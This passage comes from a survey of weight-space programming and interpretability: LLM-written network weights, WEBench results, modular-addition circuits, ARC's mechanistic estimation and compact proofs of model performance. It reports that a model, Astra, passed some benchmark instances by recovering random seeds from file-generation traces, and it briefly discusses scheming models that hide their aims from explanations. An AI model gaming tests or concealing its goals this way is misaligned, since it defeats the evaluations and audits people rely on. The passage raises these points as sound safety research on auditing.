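Language models make mistakes when they write weights, so Gross added a check. A model checker takes a mathematical model of the environment, runs the network in every state it can reach, and computes the probability that it meets a stated requirement. In 18 runs across three simulated environments, all the networks reached the best probability that any policy could achieve. Gross then set a harder requirement about keeping a fuel reserve, and all six runs ended with a network that met it. In one of them, the language model had first corrected the network against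 a list of optimal actions. That raised its agreement with the list to 98.4% but broke the safety requirement, which the network met again after a round of feedback from the model checker. A developer who checked only accuracy would have kept the unsafe version. The model checker found the problem without using the meaning of any weight, and its results are only as accurate as the model of the environment.

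### WEBench

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) presents the largest test of weight-space programming so far, the Weight Engineering Benchmark (WEBench). Its 210 tasks cover ten kinds of operation, such as repairing a damaged network, merging two networks or verifying a claim about a network. Astra attempted each of the 1,461 scored instances once. It could write and run programs to analyze the weights and could run a network at most 50 times, but it could not fit anything to a network's outputs.

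Astra passed 1,218 instances, or 83%. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also sorted the instances by what determines the right answer, which mattered a great deal. The table shows passes for some of the operations.

| Operation | The weights alone fix the answer | The answer depends on unseen real data |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a claim | 15 of 15 | 32 of 57 |
| Read a property | 40 of 40 | 65 of 126 |
| Repair damage | 59 of 59 | 25 of 79 |
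| Convert to another design | 130 of 130 | 96 of 106 |
| All ten operations | 448 of 448 | 514 of 742 |

In the remaining 271 instances, the task supplied a statistical model along with the weights, and Astra passed 256.

The overall figure of 83% would fall to 76% if the benchmark counted another 149 misses as failures. It counts a miss only if someone has shown that a permitted solution exists. The networks are also small, with at most about 400,000 learned parameters. Nearly all the failures (241 of 243) were on learned weights, but learned weights alone don't seem to explain them. Where the weights were learned, Astra failed 31% of the time when the answer depended on unseen data and 6% when it did not.

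### Exact answers

Astra passed all 15 verification tasks. In each, it had to decide whether two disguised ReLU networks, each with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, agree on every allowed input. It had to support a yes with a certificate, which is a proof that another program could check, and a no with a counterexample.

Astra rewrote each neuron as an exact expression and merged the expressions that were equal. For instance, ReLU(2x − 2y) equals 2·ReLU(x − y), and ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z. When two networks were equivalent, enough of these steps made them identical line by line.

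A related family asked for the largest output of a network with at least six hidden layers. Its builders had put the maximum on a narrow spike that random inputs do not find. Astra again simplified the network, until what remained had a form like this small example:

y = 5 + x − 2|x − 0.5|

Writing x as 0.5 + (x − 0.5) turns this into 5.5 + (x − 0.5) − 2|x − 0.5|. The sum of the last two terms is never positive, so y never exceeds 5.5, which it reaches at x = 0.5. For one real case, Astra reduced 384 neurons to 140 expressions and proved that the maximum was 372743/32768, or about 11.4. Outside the region with the spike, the output never exceeds 5.93, so a tester who sampled at random would have had little reason to suspect a value nearly twice as high. Astra passed all 20 instances.

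Some of its techniques are simple enough to check by hand. One family of recurrent networks contains clocks made of two neurons each. With a period of 3, a clock follows these rules:

- new r = ReLU(r + 1 − 3p)
- new p = ReLU(r − 3p)

Starting from r = 1 and p = 0, r runs through 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 and p through 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, so p pulses at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on. Suppose a network has one clock that pulses at steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and another that pulses at 3, 9, 15, 21. They first coincide at step 9 and then every 12 steps. If the second clock pulsed at 2, 8, 14, the two would never coincide, because the first pulses only at odd steps and the second would pulse only at even ones. A neuron that needs both pulses at once would then never fire. The arithmetic proves this, which running the network for a day could not do.

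Astra used this arithmetic, with the Chinese remainder theorem for the general case, to work out when each output of such a network starts to repeat. One output repeats after 26,966,815,349,760 steps, while a permitted run covers 1,024. Astra passed all 20 instances without running any of the networks. Reading the weights would reveal a fault planted to go off after a trillion steps, which testing would miss.

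### Where the weights are not enough

In a typical failure, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier of 20 cat and dog breeds so that it predicted ten new classes, each combining two breeds that look alike. Astra averaged the two breeds' weights, or used a blend close to the average, and failed on all ten networks.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani explain the error with two features, dark ears and a striped coat. One breed has weights (6, 0) and the other (0, 6). A photograph with dark ears and no stripes scores 6 for the first breed. Averaging the weights gives (3, 3) and lowers the score to 3, so a rival class that scores 4 now wins. Taking the larger of each pair of weights gives (6, 6) and keeps the score at 6. This rule passes on eight of the ten networks. When the researchers added the true statement that the features are never negative, Astra found the rule by itself and also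 passed eight. Astra had not tested its layer on an image in any of its 80 attempts at this family of tasks.

Two families of merging tasks show why it matters whether an assumption has been proved. If a neuron is always on, a designer can safely replace it with plain multiplication and addition. In one family, Astra proved from the signs of the weights that the neurons were always on before it merged them, and all 70 instances passed. In the other, it guessed that they were always on and tested the result on images it had made itself. One merged network agreed with the original on all 36 of these images but lost 13 percentage points of accuracy on real photographs.

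Astra passed 32 of the 57 verification instances, and these results were split even more sharply. In 30 instances, it had to say whether each of ten edits would raise or lower a classifier's recognition of a breed, and it passed all 30. In the other 27, it had to say whether each of ten repairs would bring a damaged classifier within 8 percentage points of a healthy one's accuracy, and it passed two. When the repairs were closest to the threshold, 54% of its individual verdicts were right, less than the 58% it would have scored by rejecting every repair. People who approve systems usually face the second kind of question, whether a network is good enough.

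Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested seven later models on 30 instances from the tasks where Astra had done worst. Astra had passed 43% of these instances. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 97%, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 76%, Gemini 4 Neon 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 57%, while three open-weight models passed 20% or less. All the commercial models solved the nine instances with constructed weights. On the 15 that depended on unseen photographs, Astra had passed one and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14. Part of the gain comes from selecting Astra's worst results, since Astra passed 59% across all the scored instances of the same tasks, but most of the improvement is probably real.

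So a capable reader can often predict how a network will behave on unseen data. Sometimes the weights also hold traces of the training data. Many image networks store the variance of each first-layer signal, and from 96 of these numbers Astra worked out how the colours of neighbouring pixels vary together in photographs. Astra used this to adapt a classifier to images with missing colour values, and passed 49 of 50 instances. These are still predictions, and they assume that the new photographs resemble the old ones.

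A small example from the same paper shows that complete knowledge of a network is not enough to prove that an edit improves its accuracy. A network scores the right class as h₁ and a rival class as h₂ + 1, where h₁ and h₂ are features of a photograph. An edit changes the first score to 2h₁ − 2h₂. For a photograph with features (0.75, 0), the scores go from 0.75 against 1 to 1.5 against 1, so the edit corrects a mistake. For one with features (3, 1.8), they go from 3 against 2.8 to 2.4 against 2.8, so the edit causes a mistake. Whether the edit improves accuracy overall depends on which photographs are more common. A safety case therefore needs either a claim about every allowed input, which can be proved or disproved from the weights, or evidence about the inputs that the network will receive.

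Anyone who uses a language model for this kind of audit should also check how the model got its answer. In early versions of some WEBench tasks, Astra got answers from traces left by the process that created the files. On 15 instances, it recovered the random seed used to generate a network's starting weights. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these passes and rebuilt the tasks. On one rebuilt task, Astra's score fell from four out of five to zero.

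### Which tasks have an algorithm, and what the network adds

A high-stakes task can use a network built from a known algorithm if its inputs are already well-defined quantities and someone can say what the right action is for each. Braking behind another car qualifies once sensors supply the distance and speed. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) had language models write network weights that steer a real tractor. Some clinical decisions also follow written rules. Liu and Yang cite a study by Nusrat and Nusrat of small rule-based networks for planning radiotherapy. In that study, Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights and named a planted flaw in 16 of 18. Simple programs did the job faster, and the model had more difficulty judging a healthy network.

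Tasks that depend on perception or broad knowledge mostly do not qualify. WEBench includes one family in which Astra had to write a classifier for two kinds of photographs, given only the names of the kinds. It passed five of seven instances, but only one of the three with a pass mark of 70%, which is low for a choice between two classes. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) let three language models design their own networks for answering school science questions. All three built tables of facts, which are very transparent. For a question about what helps a bird fly, the answer "hollow bones" traces back to one written sentence, and deleting a line typically changes about one answer in 3,530. The best table got 54.4% of the questions right, while a small pretrained language model fine-tuned on such questions got 82.1%.

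When a task already has a known algorithm, turning that algorithm into a network needs a reason. Maier notes that Takehi and colleagues never compared their written game-playing networks with ordinary code that used the same strategy. Lehmann made this comparison on unpublished games, and the networks came close to the writers' own Python programs but did not beat them. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found that models could write a game strategy as code before they could write it as weights. Ordinary code is also easier for most engineers to review. Gross keeps the network so that existing tools for verifying neural policies can be used, but this helps only if there is another reason to want a network.

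A better reason is that a written rule can be built into a trained network. In one WEBench family, Astra had to add a list of rules to an existing network that took strings of bits as input. The rules had to set the output for every input they matched and leave all other outputs unchanged. The detector for the pattern 101 is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), which is 1 for that pattern and 0 for the other seven three-bit patterns. When a detector fires, a second layer switches off the original output and supplies the required one. All 15 instances passed with no error on any possible input, so a developer could guarantee the outputs for the listed cases without understanding the rest of the network.

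The guarantee holds only if we can state exactly when the rule applies. Astra used a similar circuit to change a photo classifier's prediction for one breed. Astra could calculate exactly how the new neuron would change the scores whenever it fired, but had only four example photographs for judging which pictures would make the neuron fire. The edit passed on 14 of the 21 networks Astra tried it on.

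## Small trained networks read from their weights

A trained network follows a rule that nobody wrote down, so anyone reading its weights has to discover the rule and check it. Researchers have done this for several small networks. They can usually say what such a network computes, but have had far less success deducing how often it is wrong.

### Modular addition and group operations

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 is 1 on a 12-hour clock. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer had learned to add numbers modulo 113, and their account became the standard example of reverse-engineering a trained network. The transformer turns each number into an angle on a circle and uses the sine and cosine of that angle. For two numbers a and b, and an angle of w per unit, multiplication gives the angle of the sum:

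cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On a single circle the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five circles with different values of w. A wrong answer may score close to 1 on one circle but not on all five.

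Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and then tested their account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions worse, while removing the others did not.

Other networks trained on the same task worked differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the Clock and found another, which they called the Pizza. Some networks used neither, and a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes their procedures as "even more complex". On the 12-hour clock, 10 sits at −60° and 3 at 90°. The Clock adds the angles and gets 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle at 15°, and then doubles that angle. If the numbers sit opposite each other, like 1 and 7, their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A Pizza network then can't get an answer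 from that circle and has to rely on its other circles. A Clock network doesn't have this weakness, so someone who had read one and assumed that every network trained on the task worked the same way would have missed it.

Addition on a clock is a group, a set of operations in which any two combine to make another and each has one that undoes it. The 120 ways of reordering five cards form another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks trained on such groups represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. This algorithm generalizes the Clock. Stander and colleagues then concluded that networks trained to combine reorderings of five or six cards use a different algorithm, based on which subsets of the group an operation belongs to. Both teams had evidence from weights and ablations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later found structure that both accounts had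 missed and used it to prove bounds on accuracy.

Software can do part of this work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on simple algorithmic tasks and used a program called MIPS to turn them into Python code. MIPS first converts a network into a finite state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. It then looks for short formulas that reproduce the rules. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 could not solve.

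Reading a network can also show that it did not learn what its trainer intended. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes an attempt to study a small transformer and recover the rule behind its training labels. The solvers worked out how the network assigns labels. They argued that it had never learned the original rule, so recovering the rule from the network would be intractable.

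### What ARC counts as an explanation

The dispute over group operations was hard to settle partly because researchers had no agreed test of when an explanation is complete. ARC proposed one in January 2026 when it released AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of simple tasks. Under ARC's standard, an explanation of a network's performance must yield a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than measured on samples. For a network that picks one of ten positions, 10% is a very crude mechanistic estimate that anyone could give without looking at the weights. ARC therefore measures how good an estimate is in two ways.

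One way to judge an estimate of a network's accuracy made from its weights is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network is right with probability p, testing it on N random inputs estimates p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 inputs give a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. One run of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about three million. A mechanistic method matches sampling if its estimate is at least as close for the same computation. ARC averages the squared error over many networks, because an estimate for a single network could be close by luck.

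The other way, surprise accounting, counts coincidences in bits. One bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads, and ten bits is the surprise of an event with a chance of 1 in 1,024. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) adds up two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts everything the explainer checked in the network that happened to hold. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still looks after the explanation.

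ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true/false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin flip, or 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to about 106 bits. The full explanation is that the lower half of the circuit is the negation of the upper half, so one of them is always true. Confirming this takes 23 yes/no checks on the gates and leaves no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

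By this measure, ARC fully understands a network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. If training in effect picked one candidate out of 2⁴⁰, it could have produced 40 bits of coincidence, and an explanation with a total surprise of 40 bits accounts for all of it.

### Ten weights and 40 bits

The two-neuron network traced earlier is a tidied version of one that ARC trained. The trained network has the same pattern of signs but uneven weights. ARC deduced from those weights that the network gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong.

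ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the input weights became exactly +1 and −1, which does not change the outputs. The second output minus the first then has the form

a0·x0 − a1·x1

where a0 and a1 are positive and depend on which neurons are on. The on/off patterns divide the possible pairs into six regions. In four of them the two coefficients differ, but always in the direction that favours the right answer. The other two regions contain the pairs in which x0 and x1 are nearly equal, and there the network is reliable only if a0 and a1 are nearly equal too. They agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

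Suppose a0 is larger by exactly that much. The network then changes its answer at x1 = 1.00049·x0 when it should do so at x1 = x0. Given (2, 2.0005), it picks x1 as the smaller number, which is wrong. On a graph of all pairs, the errors fill two thin wedges between those two lines, one on each side of the origin. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 radian, so together they take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. ARC draws its test numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction on the graph equally likely. The error rate is therefore

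1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/12,900

The deduced rate is very close to the one ARC measured. Deducing it took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of pairs to reach the same precision.

ARC's count of the surprise goes as follows.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
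| Which coefficient is larger, in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹, in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC judges, without measuring it, that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that training applied, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal. The method was close to brute force, because ARC went through the regions one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks, so the same approach would need far more bits than the weights contain.

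### From 32 parameters to 432

AlgZoo's 32-parameter network has four neurons and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. It has too many regions for brute force to count as an explanation. ARC found approximate symmetries in the weights, which let it handle similar cases together, and produced two estimates of the accuracy that use different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the accuracy found by sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though with less confidence than in the two-neuron case. The analysis also helped ARC write better weights by hand, which are right 99.99% of the time, although a few lines of ordinary code could solve the same task.

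The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and finds the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC has put substantial effort into it and does not fully understand it. It did find five neurons, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, that depend very little on the rest. With their weights rounded, they follow these rules, where x is the number that has just arrived:

- new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)
- new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)
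- new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)
- new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)
- new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

The table shows what happens when the numbers 3, 7, 5 and 4 arrive in that order.

| Latest number | N2 | N4 | N6 | N7 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

N2 and N4 always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. N7 is the distance from the latest number up to that maximum, which in the last row is 7 − 4 = 3. N6 is the same distance with the previous number, 5, left out. The maximum is still 7, so N6 is also 3. N1 instead leaves out the number before that, 7. The maximum is then 5, so N1 is 5 − 4 = 1. The maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and it falls to the second largest, so these neurons carry information that the task requires.

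ARC extended the idea into a handwritten 22-neuron network that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima and is right 99% of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the handwritten version. Most of the 11 undecoded neurons have dense connections, so nobody can study a few of them in isolation.

The rules above are also approximate, because the real weights are only close to +1 and −1. If the weights carrying the maximum forward were 1.01, a 2 that arrived first would grow to about 2.19 by the tenth step, and a 2.1 arriving at the end would not register as a new maximum. Small discrepancies like this accumulate across steps and neurons. The rounded rules therefore describe a better network than the one ARC trained. The real network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences, probably because of the deviations that rounding removes and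 the neurons that nobody has decoded, which are the parts that would most interest a safety reviewer.

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would consider success a major breakthrough. Commenters on ARC's post made some progress. One found that the combined signals sent to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% in some subsets of cases. The commenter understood only part of how the weights produce this pattern and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

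Martin Keane found that almost every ablation badly damaged accuracy, so few neurons are idle. When Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the network was always right, which suggests that interference from the other eight numbers causes its errors. According to Keane, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and its angle gives the position of the answer. Another signal, about a quarter of the size, shows whether the largest or second-largest number came first.

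Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into an accuracy estimate, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights rather than just observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step in certain sequences, which reduces the network to a series of linear operations, but did not post an estimate. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution to ARC's challenge.

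### Estimates for random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average output of wide feed-forward networks with random weights without running them on any inputs.

For example, suppose a neuron adds two independent inputs, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The sum follows a bell curve with a variance of 2, and a textbook formula gives the average of its ReLU as 1/√π, or about 0.56. In a wide network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such values, so its input is also close to a bell curve, and the calculation can continue layer by layer. The algorithm tracks averages, variances and correlations. For greater precision, it adds higher "cumulants", which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

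Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a given small error in about 1/n of the time sampling takes. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight, adding the highest-order cumulants made the algorithm worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that sampling is often still faster in actual running time, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize their code for the hardware.

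The results for rare events are more directly relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold. Sampling 5,695 inputs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. With about the same amount of computation, the algorithm estimated probabilities 100 times smaller, around 1 in 570,000, with a relative error below 30%.

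This does not solve the 432-parameter network, which differs from these networks in three ways. It is narrow, with 16 neurons, and Wu and colleagues don't know how to match sampling on narrow networks at high precision. It is also recurrent, and in *Competing with sampling* (2025) ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, because reusing the same weights at every step lets complicated structure build up. Most importantly, it is trained. The algorithm starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, which is enough when the weights are random. Training can make a few more complicated departures matter a great deal, and the algorithm would have to identify which ones to track.

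ARC plans to supply that knowledge as "advice", which a second program would build up by monitoring training. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final layer of weights is trained. In June 2026, Mike Winer of ARC wrote that the organization did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and feeding it to an estimator, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". That month ARC also announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, that again concerns random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's new executive director gives it roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

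### Checks that need only one property

ARC's standard is stricter than many safety checks require. Suppose a reviewer of the trained two-neuron network wants to know only that it picks x1 whenever x0 is positive and x1 is negative. After x0 arrives, neuron A is positive and B is zero. When x1 arrives, both terms in A's sum are negative, so A becomes zero, and both terms in B's sum are positive, so B becomes positive. A positive B raises the second output and lowers the first, so the network picks x1. This argument uses only the signs of six weights, and it proves the property for every such pair. It takes 6 bits, compared with 40 for the full explanation, and doesn't depend on a0 and a1 being nearly equal, which accounts for 22 of those 40 bits.

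Verification programs also determined whether the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks had specific properties, without any account of the neurons. Researchers have similarly estimated the behavior of small transformers without fully understanding them. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by Jacob Hilton of ARC, describes estimates of how often trained transformers with one to four layers produce one particular rare output. Methods that used the model's internals beat ordinary sampling, but sampling that sought out inputs likely to trigger the output did better still.

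For the average accuracy of the 432-parameter network, a mechanistic estimate would add little in practice, because running the network on 10,000 random sequences gives the figure to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC competes with sampling on such easy questions because it expects that a method that can always match sampling would far outperform it on rare failures. Its example is a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to observe the catastrophe once, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each with about a million inputs and multiply the results. This works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the catastrophe would be a trillion times more likely than the estimate.

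Unlike a proof, a mechanistic estimate does not have to rule out that possibility, because it assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC defends this assumption by arguing that proofs about large networks are infeasible, because a proof has to bound every interaction between parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Mathematicians reason the same way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. The assumption is harder to accept for a reviewer who suspects a hidden fault, since such a fault is a connection that nobody has pointed out yet.

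An explanation that accounts well for a model's average performance may also miss dangerous behavior. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant doubts that such an explanation would reliably cover scheming, in which the model hides its real aims, because scheming need not affect performance. A comment under *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* suggests "fine-tuning" the explanation toward the rare failure in question, but someone would have to name that failure first, as they would when writing a specification.

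When someone can name the property to check, a proof or a targeted estimate is usually the better choice, and neither requires reading the whole network. ARC's standard suits the harder question of how often a network will fail in ways that samples are unlikely to show. Even if this work succeeds, ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be a formal object that only an algorithm would use, possibly as big as the network and just as incomprehensible.

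## Proofs of performance built from an explanation

Unlike a mechanistic estimate, a proof has to allow for every possible connection between the parts of a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of a network can still make a proof about it much shorter than trying every input. Their study is the most direct test of whether understanding a network helps to verify it. Understanding did help with a small transformer, but the shortest proofs guaranteed much less about its performance.

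### A program that never overstates accuracy

The method starts with a program, C, that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The researchers prove by hand that, for any weights at all,

C(weights) ≤ the network's true accuracy.

Running C on a particular network completes the proof for that network. If C returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The record of the run is by far the longest part of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

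Two extreme programs can give a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any understanding of the network. One always returns 0, which is a valid bound for every network but useless. The other runs the network on every possible input and returns its exact accuracy, which takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation is valuable if it leads to a program that needs far less computation than the second and still returns a high bound.

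Such a program keeps the parts of the network that the explanation covers and assumes the worst case for everything else. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer 5 points ahead of its closest rival, and an unexplained part can change that lead by at most 3. The lead is then at least 2, so the network is right. If another unexplained part can also change the lead by 3, the program has to allow for a loss of 6 and counts the network's answer as wrong, even if the two parts never both reduce the lead on the same input.

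The bound holds even if the explanation is mistaken, though a mistake can lower it. Users of the proof therefore don't have to trust whoever supplied the explanation.

### Picking the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of a transformer, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The network has one attention head and no ReLU layer. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The researchers chose four numbers because trying every input would have been infeasible with longer lists. The copies are right 99.92% of the time on average.

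The network's attention head attends more to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to by raising that number's score in the output. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence (10, 25, 40, 38), the 40 gets about 92% of the attention, the 38 gets about 8%, and the other two get almost none. The largest number gets a smaller share when the others are close to it. In (39, 39, 39, 40), the 40 gets only 53%. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the attention head. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about 1 sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger.

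Trying every input takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. The researchers' "cubic" proof takes 2²⁵, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Because attention produces a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers cannot distort the output more than copies of the worst one would, given the same largest number and last number. For (10, 25, 40, 38), the program therefore checks sequences made from 40, 38 and 10, and sequences made from 40, 38 and 25, but never has to combine 10 with 25. Each case involves at most three different numbers, so the work scales with 64³ rather than 64⁴.

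A "sub-cubic" proof also avoids going through all the triples. It groups together every number far enough below the largest and assumes the worst case within that group. If another number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the sequence as wrong without checking it. This takes only 2²¹ operations, but the guarantee drops to 70.2%.

Even that figure depends on avoiding the impossible totals that can come from adding up each part's worst case, a problem that also affects additive models with interacting features. When two parts of the network depend on the same number, Gross and colleagues move the portion that depends on it from one part to the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%.

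| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases taken separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. They measured how much each one leaves unexplained by counting the values it has to look up case by case. That count is about 2³⁰ for trying every input, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the sub-cubic ones. Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding give worse guarantees, because the explanation is only approximately true of the network and a shorter proof relies on it more heavily. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same type, though, copies of the network that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get better guarantees.

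### What a guarantee of 95.3% leaves open

An average copy of the network gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 sequences unproved. These include every error, but also more than 770,000 sequences that the network gets right, and the proof doesn't show which are which. Someone looking for faults could find them all by running the network on only the unproved sequences, about a twentieth of the total. For sequences of four numbers, though, trying every sequence is feasible and gives a better answer.

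The case for the method is stronger on longer lists, because trying every list of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof finished in under two minutes and guaranteed accuracy of at least 88.4% on average. Gross and colleagues also estimated the accuracy by sampling and got 99.5%. Sampling is therefore better for anyone who only wants to know the average, but the proof gives certainty about the inputs it covers.

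That certainty matters more for safety than the percentage does. A guarantee of 95.3% over evenly distributed sequences would allow a network to fail on every sequence that starts with 13, since these make up only 1.6% of the total. Such a network would be nearly useless to people who mostly entered those sequences. The proofs can partly address this because they bound accuracy separately for different groups of inputs, which can then be weighted by how often they will occur. The method also works with scores other than accuracy, such as one that penalizes a particular dangerous output, but someone has to specify that output first. Gross and colleagues left the difference between exact numbers and the computer's rounded ones to later work.

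### Small errors that multiply

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is that small unexplained errors can add up to an enormous worst-case error. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices, or tables of weights. The explanation covers the main pattern in each matrix but not the remainder, which looks like noise.

In the most closely studied copy, the product of the four remainders changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. On the same scale, adding 1 to a number raises its score by about 7, so the remainders hardly affect which number gets the most attention. But the program can only establish this by multiplying the matrices together, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid.

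One alternative is to calculate the most that each remainder could stretch any list of numbers. The four results are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and combining them gives a bound of 43, while the true figure is below 1.85. An error of 43 would be enough for 34 to get as much attention as 40. A way of measuring the matrices that takes less computation gives a bound of 2,732, which would make every comparison between numbers from 0 to 63 meaningless. The researchers' best method that takes similarly little computation gives 97. When they used it in place of a method that takes more computation, the average guarantee fell from about 60% to 28%.

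The real errors stay small because consecutive matrices stretch a list most in different directions. A short proof can use this only if there is a short reason for the mismatch, and Gross and colleagues speculate that for noise there often isn't one. As a result, parts of the network that do almost nothing can still ruin a proof. With one crude bound on the direct path from the last number to the output, the guarantee fell to 0.0003%.

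If they are right, better explanations won't fully solve the problem in larger networks, which have more matrices to multiply. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. ARC, which funded the project, does this with its mechanistic estimates.

### Proofs as a test of rival explanations

Two teams had given conflicting accounts of how networks learn to combine reorderings of five cards. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into proofs to see how much each one accounted for. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer. Every network was right on all 14,400 pairs of reorderings, so the accuracy was already known.

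In their own explanation, a network represents the task with a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each reordering moves the points onto one another. If a network did exactly this, the right answer would be ahead by the same margin for every pair, so running it on one pair would be enough to check all 14,400.

Real networks follow the explanation only approximately. The program therefore builds an idealized network that follows it exactly, and runs that network once to find how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead is larger than that distance, the real network must also be right.

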